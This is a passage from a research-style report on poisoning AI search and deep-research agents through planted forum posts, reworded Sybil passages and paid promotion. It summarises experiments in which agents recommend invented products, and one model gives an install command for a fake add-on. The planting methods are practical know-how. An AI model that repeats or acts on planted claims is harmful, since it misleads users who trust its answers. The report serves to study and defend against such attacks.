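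Altering three pages per topic raised the overall mention rate to 40.9% for Co-STORM, 45.8% for STORM and 32.8% for OmniThink. Altering every page from one section of a site, such as a subreddit (a Reddit forum on one subject), raised STORM's rate to 51.4%. OmniThink's rate fell to 20.0%, even though it received the planted text in 86.4% of runs.

Results also varied widely by topic. For muscle-building supplements, Co-STORM and STORM never retrieved the chosen page, so the attack could not begin. For alternatives to the roadside assistance company AAA, Co-STORM named the invented firm in two thirds of exposed runs and STORM in all of them. For cryptocurrencies, Co-STORM named the invented currency in 30% of exposed runs and STORM in none. The researchers suggest that a language model is more sceptical of an unknown currency than of an unknown towing service. The currency's name, BananaCoin,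 probably also made it less believable. Each topic had only 11 to 33 questions, so each topic's rate comes from only a few runs.

### How much text it takes

The researchers varied the length of the planted text on the Xfinity topic. Eight words were enough to get the page cited, but Co-STORM then named the product in only 15.4% of exposed runs. At about 21 words, roughly the length of an ordinary snippet, it named the product every time, so a 131-word text could not improve on that rate. STORM also named the product most often when the text was about one sentence long, while OmniThink's results showed no clear pattern. At 13 words, Co-STORM's rate was 72.2%, compared with 41.2% for a text of the same length on the same topic in the main experiment, so some of the differences between lengths must come from chance or small changes in wording.

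In 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, Hal Triedman, one of the researchers, said that a short text is especially convincing to a language model when it closely resembles the query. The experiment made this resemblance likely because GPT-4o-mini wrote the planted passages from a prompt that included four fifths of the questions in each topic. An attacker doesn't need to know exactly what a user will type, but these passages drew on a good sample of it.

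An agent that opens a whole page reads the planted text along with everything else on the page, which dilutes it. The researchers added about 130 words to the end of complete Reddit threads, three per topic, and these additions made up between 0.5% and 3.9% of all the text the agents retrieved. Among reports written after exposure to the planted text, Co-STORM still named the product in 52.5%, STORM in 40.6% and OmniThink in 29.7%. Across all reports, the rates were 18.8%, 30.7% and 18.3% respectively.

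The paper's abstract gives two ranges, 38–51% and 30–53%, as citation rates. According to its results tables, both are mention rates that count only the runs in which the agent retrieved the page. The first range is for a single altered snippet and the second is for three full threads. Press reports that quote the abstract therefore make the attack look more successful than it was.

### Supplement questions from Reddit

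After a draft of the paper appeared, moderators of a forum on medical supplements said they were already fighting similar spam. Zhang and colleagues then tested Co-STORM on 460 questions adapted from Reddit posts, mostly about compounds such as research peptides, for which there is little good evidence. The planted text was written as if by a user who had found one compound disappointing and switched to another, made-up one.

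Co-STORM received the planted text in 99 runs (21.5%) and named the invented compound in 46 (10%). Exposure was much lower than in the main experiment because the questions were more varied, so fewer of them led to the same pages. But when the agent did receive the text, it named the compound in 46.5% of runs, close to its rate in the main experiment. One report presented as a finding that some users had switched to the invented compound for better energy and recovery.

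All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The researchers chose their target pages after watching which ones the agents retrieved, which an outsider can do with an open agent but not with a commercial one that hides its searches. They did not test how long a planted comment would last before a moderator removed it. A new comment also might not appear in a search snippet, which shows only a few words from a thread that may have hundreds of comments. On the other hand, a real attacker could use fake accounts to vote a comment to the top, whereas the researchers always put the text at the end, where an agent is most likely to cut it off.

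### Commercial agents and live posts

Zhang and colleagues put the same 176 questions to OpenAI Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research and examined the citations, but did not attack either agent. Both agents search from their companies' own servers, so testing an attack would have required publishing falsehoods on the real web, which the researchers considered unethical. User-generated content accounted for 623 of Gemini's 5,157 citations (12.1%) and three of the 748 from OpenAI's agent (0.4%). Gemini cited one YouTube video about cancelling Xfinity 19 times.

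This comparison suggests that Gemini is more exposed, but it does not show that OpenAI's agent is safe. OpenAI's agent may read forums that it does not cite, and it cites far fewer sources of any kind, about four per report compared with Gemini's 29.

Liu and colleagues published articles on the live web to test ordinary AI search, which answers in seconds, rather than deep-research agents. In April 2026 they posted 27 articles on nine public platforms, about an invented concept, an invented product and an opinion. They included distinctive phrases and numbers to make the articles traceable, then questioned ten services every day for a week. Eight of the ten cited an article about the invented concept. Of all 1,004 answers, 17.5% cited one of the articles and 7.5% repeated one of the planted details.

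Here, too, services could cite an article without repeating its details. After first citing the article about the invented concept, Perplexity cited it in 37.1% of its answers but never repeated a planted detail, while Grok cited it in 93.7% and repeated a detail in 53.3%. Services were harder to influence on subjects with more existing coverage. After first citing an article, they repeated the planted details in 32.2% of answers about the invented concept but in only 3.5% of those about the opinion, which was on a subject that already had plenty of coverage.

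The choice of site mattered more than the number of posts. The researchers wrote five pairs of matching articles about obscure places and put one of each pair on a site that AI services often cite and the other on a site they rarely or never cite. The article on the often-cited site always appeared first. On one of the less-cited sites, it took 20 posts to get any response, and 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress blog got none within a week. A Sybil attacker with dozens of new domains may therefore do worse than someone with one account on an often-cited platform.

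Liu and colleagues also paid a marketing firm $14 to promote an invented research method. The firm published 13 posts on five platforms within 28 minutes of payment, using accounts with a history of unrelated posts. Within an hour of the last post, ByteDance's chatbot Doubao cited one of them and repeated its details. An attacker therefore needs no technical skill, though one purchase is not enough to tell how often this works.

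### Research on generative engine optimisation

The firm was selling generative engine optimisation, which aims to get content into the answer itself and not just into a list of links (Yuan and Sun, 2026, *AgenticGEO*). Yuan and Sun's system automatically rewrites pages for this purpose and learns which changes work.

Much of this research treats visibility as success. GEO-Bench, an early benchmark from 2024, measures whether AI systems cite a page more often after its owner rewrites it. More citations don't necessarily leave the reader worse off, since a clearer page about a good product may deserve more attention. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the harm directly in *SafeGEO*. They collected 600 shopping questions about products such as baby monitors and office chairs, each with a shortlist of products whose real features they had recorded. They then rewrote one seller's page to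 promote a product that was worse than the best option or failed one of the buyer's requirements.

The most effective rewrites put the inferior product in the model's top three up to 83.2 percentage points more often. Some pages claimed a feature that the product lacked, and others left out an important limitation. One technique made a seller's page look like an independent buyer's guide, so that one seller appeared to be two separate sources. The experiment gave the page directly to the model, so it measured the effect of the wording but not how hard it is to get the page found.

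*Lazy Grounding* (2026) found that search agents can go wrong when they find accurate pages that nearly fit the question. For example, a user might ask for a Mexican restaurant that is open on Mondays, and the agent might find a page about one that fits the rest of the query but is closed on Mondays. *Lazy Grounding* warns that sellers could publish such pages on purpose, and a filter that looks for false claims would miss them.

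### Do newer models resist better?

Tests on models released in 2026 have produced very different results. Most of these tests either put the planted page in the search results or count only the cases where the agent saw it, so their figures correspond to the Cornell experiment's rate of mention after exposure, not its overall rate.

The closest comparison is *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which let ten agents search a private collection of 72,039 real web pages and 770 planted ones and choose which to open. When the planted pages only asserted that an invented brand was good, agents that saw the brand recommended it between 26.6% and 59.7% of the time. The rate was 29.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 33.3% for GPT-5.6-sol. Both rates are lower than those of all three Cornell agents with one altered page, but four of the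 ten models had higher rates than any of the three. The comparison is inexact because this test used many planted pages and only shopping questions.

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested 13 models on questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. The attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Flash in 31.4% of cases, against GPT-5.4-mini in 0.8% and against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. By contrast, Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to recommend an invented product in 49.8% of cases. Across the 12 models they tested, the rate ranged from 13.3% to 73.8%.

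The same model can score 0% and 49.8% because one attack was easier to detect than the other. Chen and colleagues added newly written promotional pages, which Claude often flagged as possibly coordinated, answering from the other sources instead. Luo and Chen took real pages from the top three search results and changed only the brand name, so each page still read like a genuine review. They also gave their models a fixed set of ten pages and no way to search for more. That probably made the task harder, since Bi and colleagues found that two models recommended fake brands less often when they could search for themselves.

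In this experiment too, the results varied by subject. On average, the models recommended an invented restaurant or other dining option in 81.7% of cases but an invented phone or computer in only 22.8%. Luo and Chen attribute the difference to the models' existing knowledge, because knowledge of the main phone makers is a reason to doubt a new one.

They also found that a single altered page had little effect unless it was the first search result. In first place it fooled the two most vulnerable models in 27% of cases, while in any lower position the rate across six models was between 1% and 4%. The public can often write to the page in first place, since user-generated pages held that position in 52.4% of the searches. Chen and colleagues found no significant effect of position, but they tested only one model, with three planted pages at once.

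An agent can check the first search result against others, but it may not do so. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built an artificial web of 15,476 articles and placed one false article at the top of the agent's first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, although several truthful articles were available and the agent could continue for up to 100 rounds. The six models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, rarely searched more when sources disagreed and remained confident in their wrong answers.

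A model that resists planted text in one kind of task may not resist it in another. Chen and colleagues also asked models about add-ons for OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, in ten situations where a bad choice could have serious consequences. GPT-5.4-mini, which had rejected almost every planted product, accepted the invented add-on in all ten and gave the command to install it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time, but it also gave no useful answer in any of the ten cases when the search results contained no planted text.

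## How a model weighs sources that agree

An agent that searches the web often retrieves several pages that make the same claim, and its answer depends on how much weight it gives their agreement. That agreement is strong evidence only if the authors did not copy one another, and a Sybil attack hides the copying. Many models are misled by this, often more easily when each copy is worded differently. Some of the newest models take a shared origin into account, but mainly in tests that disclose it.

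### Six sources or one

Suppose a user wants to know whether a certain restaurant is the best in town. Before reading anything, the user gives this a probability of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. Six websites then recommend the restaurant. Each is three times as likely to do so if it really is the best as if it is not. If the sites are independent, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds by three for each site:

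(1/99) × 3⁶ = 729/99 ≈ 7.4,

which is a probability of about 88%. If five of the sites copied the sixth, only one recommendation counts. The odds are then 3 to 99, and the probability is about 3%. The user sees six recommendations either way.

The sites are independent if, once we know whether the restaurant is the best, learning one site's opinion no longer helps us predict what the others will write. Independent sites may well agree, because they may all be correct. If the owner planted the original recommendation and would have done so regardless of the food, even that recommendation provides no evidence, and the probability stays at 1%.

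Wittgenstein describes a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys another copy of the same paper to check it. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) cites this example as a warning against double counting.

Many real sources are neither fully independent nor exact copies. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a standard result for sources whose errors follow a normal distribution with the same variance and have a correlation of ρ with one another. Together, *k* such sources are worth

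k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, six sources are worth about 1.7, and even a thousand are worth slightly less than two.

A reader can use this formula only if they know the correlation, and they may not be able to work it out from the reports. Bara proves that no method can always tell from the reports alone whether they share an origin, because the same set of reports could come from one piece of evidence or from several. In an experiment, Bara had a language model produce reports from synthetic documents and combined them as if they were independent. The resulting range of likely values contained the true value 94.0% of the time with one report, but only 26.3% of the time with 32 reports from the same evidence, because each additional report narrowed the range without adding much information.

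### Five texts among millions

The best-known early evidence that a few planted passages can change an answer concerns retrieval from a fixed database (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). In *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), the researchers chose a wrong answer for each target question and added five texts supporting it to a database of 2,681,468 clean texts. On one set of questions, the system gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time, although the attacker had no access to its inner workings. Five other attacks succeeded less than 70% of the time on the same questions. The summary of the version published at a 2025 security conference gives a lower figure of 90%.

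These rates do not show that agreement among the texts affected the model's answers. The researchers wrote the texts for questions they already knew and put them directly into the database. Texts that match a question so closely may push correct passages out of the search results, leaving the model nothing to compare the false ones with. To measure the effect of agreement, an experiment has to give the model some correct passages too.

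### Six planted passages and four outcomes

Lee and Kim published such an experiment in July 2026, in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*. They took 3,145 questions from two public collections. For each question, a small language model wrote six passages of about 100 words that supported the same wrong answer in different words. A larger model checked the passages, and Lee and Kim dropped any group in which three or more passages supported only the correct answer, keeping 2,982 groups. On average, two passages in the same group shared 32% of their combined distinct words.

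Five models then answered the questions from ten passages each. In the main test of how models handle conflicting passages, called forced exposure, the ten were always the six planted passages, two that supported the correct answer, and two fillers. Lee and Kim classified each answer as the correct answer, the attacker's answer, an abstention, or any other error.

| Model | Correct with no planted text | Correct under forced exposure | Attacker's answer | Abstention | Other error |
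|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.7% | 18.9% | 21.2% | 36.0% | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 46.4% | 14.6% | 17.4% | 48.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 44.9% | 18.4% | 21.0% | 19.5% | 41.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.9% | 13.9% | 22.2% | 42.8% | 21.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.6% | 12.3% | 16.1% | 48.3% | 23.3% |

Without planted text, the models gave the attacker's answer about 1% of the time or less. Their scores were low even then, partly because an answer had to match an accepted form exactly.

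Lee and Kim also ran a less artificial test, in which the planted passages competed with ordinary ones for the ten places. With one of the two search methods, planted passages filled an average of 3.75 places, and the models gave the attacker's answer to between 14.6% and 21.7% of the questions.

### What the attack success rate leaves out

Most earlier studies of such attacks reported only how often the model gave the attacker's answer. By that measure, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B did equally badly under forced exposure, at about 21%. But Qwen abstained almost twice as often, while GPT-OSS more often gave some other wrong answer. Users who get no answer can look elsewhere, but they may act on a wrong one. Part of the difference between the models comes from a length limit in the test, which cut off between 14% and 23% of GPT-OSS's answers. The test counted these as other errors.

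Lee and Kim also tracked answers to individual questions. Of the questions Qwen2.5-72B had answered correctly without planted text, it still answered 30.4% correctly under forced exposure. It gave the attacker's answer to 26.2%, abstained on 31.4% and made another error on 12.0%. The model therefore lost almost 70% of its correct answers, but the usual success rate would count only the 26% where it gave the attacker's answer. That matters if the attacker is a competitor or a censor who only needs the model to stop giving the right answer, whether or not it repeats a particular lie.

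However, the benchmark's headline figure exaggerates the hidden damage. Lee and Kim stress that abstentions and other errors made up 47% to 66% of answers when planted passages competed for places, but these outcomes were slightly more common in every model without any planted text. For Qwen2.5-72B, they fell from 52.1% without planted text to 47.4% with it. The comparison of individual questions is better evidence because it counts only answers that the planted text changed.

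### Identical copies and varied wording

In a smaller test within the benchmark, Lee and Kim used 500 questions and one model, Qwen2.5-72B, to compare the varied passages with six near-identical copies of one passage. Both conditions again included two correct passages.

| Planted passages | Correct | Attacker's answer | Abstention | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-identical copies | 16.4% | 4.0% | 38.2% | 41.4% |
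| Varied wording | 19.2% | 22.8% | 30.8% | 27.2% |

The model gave the attacker's answer more than five times as often when the passages varied in wording as when they were copies. Varied wording also evades a simple filter for duplicate text. The model gave slightly fewer correct answers with the copies than with the varied passages, but the copies mostly led it to abstain or to make an error that the attacker had not chosen.

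The experiment cannot distinguish between two explanations for this result. The model may have treated the varied passages as separate sources and discounted the copies. It could also be that six different passages gave the model six chances to find a clear statement of the wrong answer, whereas six copies of a badly written passage are no clearer than one. Weak passages were fairly common. When Lee and Kim checked 100 of the varied groups by hand, only 76 met their strictest standard for supporting the attacker's answer.

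It also used the same mix of six planted, two correct and two filler passages throughout, so we don't know how the results would change with two planted passages or four correct ones. The models are old too. GPT-OSS-120B dates from 2025 and the other four from 2024.

### What models find convincing

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) tested which features of a page persuade a model. The researchers gave models conflicting pages and altered the text to see what changed their answers. Making a page more relevant to the question had a large effect, while many stylistic changes that sway human readers had no effect or made the page less persuasive. An attacker can exploit this by repeating the words of the question, much as the sentences planted by Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech did.

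A source's presentation seems to affect whether research agents believe it. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested misleading sources on six combinations of agent and model. The agents adopted the false conclusion in 61.0% of cases when the source looked like an academic paper, compared with 53.0% for a blog, 44.0% for a news article and 37.5% for a social media post. The source's apparent authority made less difference, with rates of 61.0% for high authority and 46.2% for low. This helps forgers, who can copy a paper's layout more easily than an institution's reputation.

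*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested how the source alone affects which facts a model favours. The researchers showed 13 open models two tables with conflicting facts about an invented person or thing, each attributed to an invented source. The models generally favoured governments over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, so fake followers could make a fake account more persuasive.

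Repetition overturned these preferences. When two social media users each posted the same table, all 13 models preferred it to the government's, and their preferences shifted by 33.9 points on average. The shift was 30.0 points when one user posted the table twice, but only 6.2 points when a single table carried both users' names, so the models were responding mainly to repeated text and little to the number of people behind it. Telling the models to ignore simple repetition helped, but in most cases did not restore their original preferences.

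This seems to conflict with Lee and Kim's finding that identical copies rarely produced the attacker's answer. The results may differ because Schuster and colleagues made the models choose between two answers, while Lee and Kim's models could abstain or answer something else. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that most models give exact repetitions much less weight than separate messages.

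### Rewording one source

If a model ignores exact copies, an attacker can reword them. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) compared how often models changed their initial answer when it was contradicted by several documents from different websites and when it was contradicted by several paraphrases of one document. All four models tested changed their answer more often with the paraphrases. Gemini 2.5 did so 75.6% of the time with paraphrases and 63.7% with different documents, and Llama-3.1-70B did so 69.8% and 62.9% of the time.

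Different documents changed Llama's answer more often than paraphrases did when there were only one or two, but paraphrases overtook them as the number grew. The advantage of paraphrases also shrank when the model began with one document on each side, and for Llama different documents then had more influence. A search that returns dissenting pages may therefore give an agent some protection. Asking the models to reason step by step barely changed their answers.

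Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, separated repetition from wording more directly. They gave four models false claims about invented people, so the models could not rely on prior knowledge. Each claim appeared in one or more news reports from invented outlets, and the models had to judge whether it was true. The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted.

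| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three reworded reports | Three identical reports with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

Llama and phi4 treated reprints as confirmation and showed no clear response to the note. The number of outlets influenced Llama, since three copies from a single outlet did not sway it at all. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly everything after one report, so repetition could add little. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted reworded reports significantly more often than identical ones, the pattern Lee and Kim found in Qwen.

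More copies of a report did not always make models more likely to accept its claim. Llama and phi4 accepted 44% and 50% of claims when given ten identical reports, which was less than when given three. When Metales and colleagues attributed three identical reports to Reuters, AP and BBC News, phi4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted fewer claims than when the outlets were invented, perhaps because the same text from three rival newsrooms looks suspicious.

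### Agreement among agents

Some systems put a question to several AI agents, let them read one another's answers and then take a vote or ask for a joint conclusion. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) summarises the research on these debates. An early study found that debate made answers more accurate. A later one found no significant gain over agents that answered separately, when the researchers combined both groups' answers in the same way.

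*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that pressure from a majority discourages agents from correcting errors independently, even though overturning a wrong consensus improved the final result more than anything else did. An attacker who supplies several of the agents can create that pressure deliberately.

*Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activity of four models as they gave in to scripted peers who unanimously gave a wrong answer. Each question depended on an intermediate fact, as a question about where a book's author was born depends on who wrote the book. When a model switched to the peers' answer, its internal activity still contained the intermediate fact behind its original answer. Its agreement was therefore partly superficial, but anyone counting votes would have seen a consensus. One small model, Qwen3.5-4B, gave in on 8% of questions when it could see its own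 earlier answer and on 89% when the researchers hid it.

In that experiment, all the peers opposed the model. An attacker with only a few agents in a group can't apply that much pressure at the start, but the group may amplify their influence. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) found that a slight bias in individual agents, combined with their tendency to conform, can lock a whole group into a biased view. Groups of different kinds of agents were less prone to this. This finding doesn't establish how few hostile agents it would take to sway a group.

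An attacker may not need to control any agents if the agents all read the same material. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) reports a test in which agents with a shared feed accepted a rumour more than half the time, whether the group decided by majority vote or a judge with access to the original material reviewed its conclusions. The agents' explanations could differ and still depend on the same unverified link between facts.

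This weakness predates AI. Condorcet's jury theorem holds that if jurors judge independently and each is right more often than not, a large enough jury is almost certain to be right. Bara cites 2004 work by Dietrich and List showing how this conclusion can fail when all the jurors rely on the same evidence. If that evidence is misleading, adding jurors makes the jury more likely to reach the wrong verdict.

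### Do newer models check for independence?

Newer models can take into account whether sources share an origin, but they do so unevenly. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested 13 models on invented disputes in which the prompt described the original record behind each report. In one comparison, two messengers either passed on the same record or brought separate ones. This changed GPT-5.4's choice in a net 75.0% of cases and GPT-6 Sol's in a net 42.3%. In another test, which also varied the sources' past accuracy, independence shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 70.2 points, Claude Opus 4.7's by 55.0 and GPT-6 Sol's by only 0.7. GPT-6 Sol relied heavily on past accuracy in the study's other tests, so a source that had been accurate before might persuade it even without new evidence.

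*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models could tell when several medical papers came from one clinical trial but still gave too much weight to the papers' agreement.

The strongest models do better when the prompt contains everything they need. Shao and colleagues gave four models three reports from each of two sources. Each report was 65% likely to be right, and the prompt disclosed how closely the errors within each source were related, which was enough to calculate the correct probability. Three agreeing reports from one source should count as three if their errors are independent, as about 1.7 if the correlation is 0.3, and as one if they are copies.

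The researchers then told the models to count each source only once. When the errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this instruction in all 744 cases. Their answers got worse by almost exactly as much as a perfect reasoner's would have, so their answers without the instruction must have been very nearly correct. For the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction made answers worse when the errors were independent and better when the reports were copies. A blanket rule to count each source once can therefore make a capable model's answers worse.

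All of these tests supplied the origins of the reports, which web pages rarely do. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often flagged promotional pages as possibly coordinated, which is some evidence that a model can become suspicious unprompted. But better reasoning cannot remove the limit that Bara proved. If the text is not enough to determine where the reports came from, an agent has to guess or find more evidence, such as who owns a site or which page appeared first.

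*Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) points out that a system counts evidence twice if it mistakes a copy for a new observation, and throws evidence away if it mistakes a new observation for a copy. Too much suspicion can also make a model reject true claims. When the note said that three reports shared one source, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every false claim but also every true claim about the invented people, although it had accepted most claims that came with a single report and no note.

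## How unreliable claims come to look normal

Web pages rarely show where a claim began, and copying removes the few clues there are. Suppose a local blog quotes one of the restaurant owner's fake reviews without naming the account. An editor adds the restaurant to the neighbourhood's Wikipedia article and cites the blog. A chatbot then tells a tourist that the restaurant is known for the best food in town, a travel site publishes that answer in a guide, and a crawler saves the guide. Nobody after the owner has lied, but a reader of the guide can't tell that a single person started the claim.

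There is some evidence for every link in this chain, though not of the same kind:

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A hidden actor publishes a claim | Observed |
| Other sites copy it | Observed |
| An encyclopedia, a post or a news site links to it | Observed |
| A chatbot repeats it without its source | Observed in audits |
| Someone publishes the chatbot's text as an ordinary page | Observed for AI text in general, only simulated for false claims |
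| That page influences a later answer or a later model | Shown in experiments, only proposed for planted claims on the live web |

### Copies and citations

The Pravda network hides who runs it and copies Russian state media. Other sites copy the same material. The Alliance for Securing Democracy (2024), a research group at the German Marshall Fund, worked with two partners on a tool that finds matching text across websites. Its case studies of sites that copy Russian material include a tantric yoga site, an outlet linked to Hezbollah and a global news aggregator. Chinese text spreads in a similar way. Only 12% of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched to state-coordinated articles came from known government or news sites.

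The next step is a citation from a site that people trust. DFRLab and the Finnish company CheckFirst searched Wikipedia for links to the Pravda network and found 1,907 of them on 1,672 pages in 44 languages (*Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, March 2025). Russian pages had 922 and Ukrainian pages 580, together 79% of the total. English pages had 133 and French pages 28. The most frequently linked site was crimea-news.com, an early part of the network.

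These are small numbers for an encyclopedia with tens of millions of articles, and a link does not mean that the article repeats Kremlin claims. Many of the Ukrainian pages, for example, documented Russian military losses. DFRLab describes some of the patterns as strategic, but counting links does not reveal who added them or why. An editor who needed a source for a regional election could have found one of these sites through an ordinary search. The links are still harmful because the source looks like a local newspaper to readers, when its text may have come from RT or an anonymous Telegram channel.

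On X, Community Notes that mentioned the Pravda network's domains mostly debunked claims rather than supported them. These notes are short corrections that volunteers attach to misleading posts. DFRLab and CheckFirst examined 153 that mentioned the domains between late 2023 and early 2025. About 110 gave evidence against a claim, and about 70 called something fake or fabricated. A few used Pravda articles to support a claim. Counting all 153 as signs of the network's influence would therefore overstate it.

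Ordinary websites were much less critical. ISD's *Link by link* (2025) identified 919 sites outside the Pravda network that linked to it between July 2024 and July 2025. Analysts read one page from each of the 303 sites that published in English. On 81% of these pages, the writer treated the Pravda article as credible and did not disclose its origin. Another 11% mentioned that the article was Russian but not that it belonged to an information operation, and 5% had the link only somewhere peripheral, such as a comment section. Only 3% challenged the article and explained what the network was.

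More than three quarters of the pages came from commentary sites, which range from political magazines to personal blogs. But 34 sites with over a million visits a month, including The Atlantic, Politico and Forbes, also linked to the network uncritically. The 81% is a share of sites, not of all links, and it does not mean that 81% of the linked articles were false. For example, a journalist may cite a Pravda page for an accurate quotation from a Russian minister.

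ISD also reports that the uncritical pages were more popular, with over 22,000 reactions and shares on social media compared with about 9,500 for the critical ones. These totals do not show that readers prefer the uncritical version, because there were about 245 uncritical pages and only about nine critical ones. The average critical page received more than ten times as many reactions and shares, though one or two popular fact-checks could account for most of that difference.

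Search engines treat links as a sign of quality, so ISD warns that even a critical link may help a Pravda page rise in the results. ISD did not measure whether any page rose.

### How a claim survives without support

Audits have already found chatbots omitting the sources of unreliable claims. In the Demos test of claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, 31% of answers used the claims without mentioning their source. Omitting the source can do damage even if it adds no false detail. For example, shortening "A Telegram channel alleges that the village has fallen" to "the village has fallen" keeps the detail but removes the reader's reason to doubt it.

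*FACTWASH* (2026) presents a program that looks for such changes when an AI system rewrites a source as a note in its memory. The program flags missing attributions and claims stated with more certainty than in the source. In a small hand-labelled sample, 27 of the 29 bad notes instead contained something that was not in the source. Hearsay that turns into fact is a real problem, but it may be less common than invention.

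A claim can also survive when every writer is careful with it. In *When Generated Information Returns*, Liu (2026) simulated small communities in which AI writers produced articles from material that others had posted. Each writer received twelve items per round, of which six stated a falsehood, two stated the truth, and two provided context. In the last three of five rounds, the other two were either the writers' own previous articles or new outside material. Liu ran both versions with four models and twelve facts, such as where NASA held a science briefing.

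In the final round, 92 of 96 articles contained the complete false claim when the writers received their own earlier work, compared with 85 of 96 when they did not. But fewer articles endorsed the claim when the writers received that work, 14 compared with 22. A typical article reported that most community posts placed the briefing in Houston, although it took place in Washington. Because that sentence describes the posts accurately, a fact-checker might let it pass, but the next writer would still read the name of the wrong city.

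The effect of recirculation was small and uneven, with six of the seven additional articles coming from one model, Kimi-K2.6. The claim was common even without recirculation because false items outnumbered true ones by three to one in the steady supply of outside material. In a second experiment, Liu removed the false detail from earlier articles before the models read them. This made almost no difference across the twelve facts. In one run, 36 of 48 articles included the claim without rejecting it whether or not the detail was removed, because the outside items still supplied it. A campaign that keeps publishing therefore has little need for the models to repeat its claims.

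### When AI text becomes a source

AI-written text is now common on the web, though nobody knows how many chatbot answers end up as web pages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl archives dated from 2019 to 2026. The study used two AI detectors and corrected for their errors, which differ by language and type of site. By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share had grown by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year since then.

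The figure was 11.6% on the domains with the most important links from other sites and 27.5% on the least connected ones, such as those of small businesses and local clubs. These estimates include text that people wrote and then asked a chatbot to tidy up, and they do not measure accuracy. But they show that a developer who trains a model on a recent crawl will train it partly on the output of older models, unless filters remove that output.

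AI-generated text can return to AI systems faster through search. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) ran an AI-text detector on the pages that ChatGPT cited for about a thousand questions. The detector classified 38.9% of the pages as wholly or partly AI-generated in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. Druck and Smith work for Graphite, a company that tracks AI answers, and did not correct these figures for the detector's errors.

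They then simulated what happens when a model finds its own work. A model answered a question ten times from a set of web pages. A model then expanded one answer into an article, and the researchers replaced one of the original pages with it and repeated the process. For questions such as who the best streamers on Twitch are, they called the answers "collapsed" when all ten named exactly the same people or products.

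At the start, 3% of these questions had collapsed. Replacing a single page raised this to 22.8%, not far below the 28.7% from replacing every page at once. Of all 1,528 simulations, which covered several models and designs, 79.6% ended in collapse. The models cited their own articles more often than the number of those articles would predict, even after the researchers controlled for page quality.

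In the Twitch example, one streamer went from appearing in half of the answers to all of them, while another who had appeared often dropped out. Neither change involved a falsehood. The simulation left out new human writing, which would slow the process on the real web. Druck and Smith did not plant a claim, so it remains a guess that an invented restaurant could become a regular answer in the same way if it happened to appear in an early one.

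### Model collapse and the replies to it

A similar narrowing can occur in training. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., *Nature*, 2024) reports that when each generation of a model learns from the previous generation's output, rare material disappears first, and that later output may bear little resemblance to the original data.

Chance alone is enough to cause this. Suppose one page in 1,000 mentions a certain fact, and the next model learns from 1,000 pages with the same mix of content. The probability that none of them mentions the fact is

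(1 − 1/1000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

If one generation of models loses a fact and the original pages are gone, no later generation can recover it. Models also make their own errors, which the next generation learns.

Shumailov and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a small language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text, then training each successor on its predecessor's output. Performance fell, and later models produced text that the first would never have generated. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation, performance degraded only slightly.

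Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers do not discard older web data each time they train a model. They tested this by training series of small language models on simple children's stories. The error rose when each generation's output replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to all the earlier data.

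They also proved a version of this result for a simple statistical model. If synthetic data replace the old data, each generation adds the same amount of error, so the total after *n* generations grows in proportion to *n*. If the data accumulate, the *i*th generation adds only 1/*i*² as much. The total is then

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …,

which never exceeds about 1.64, however many generations follow.

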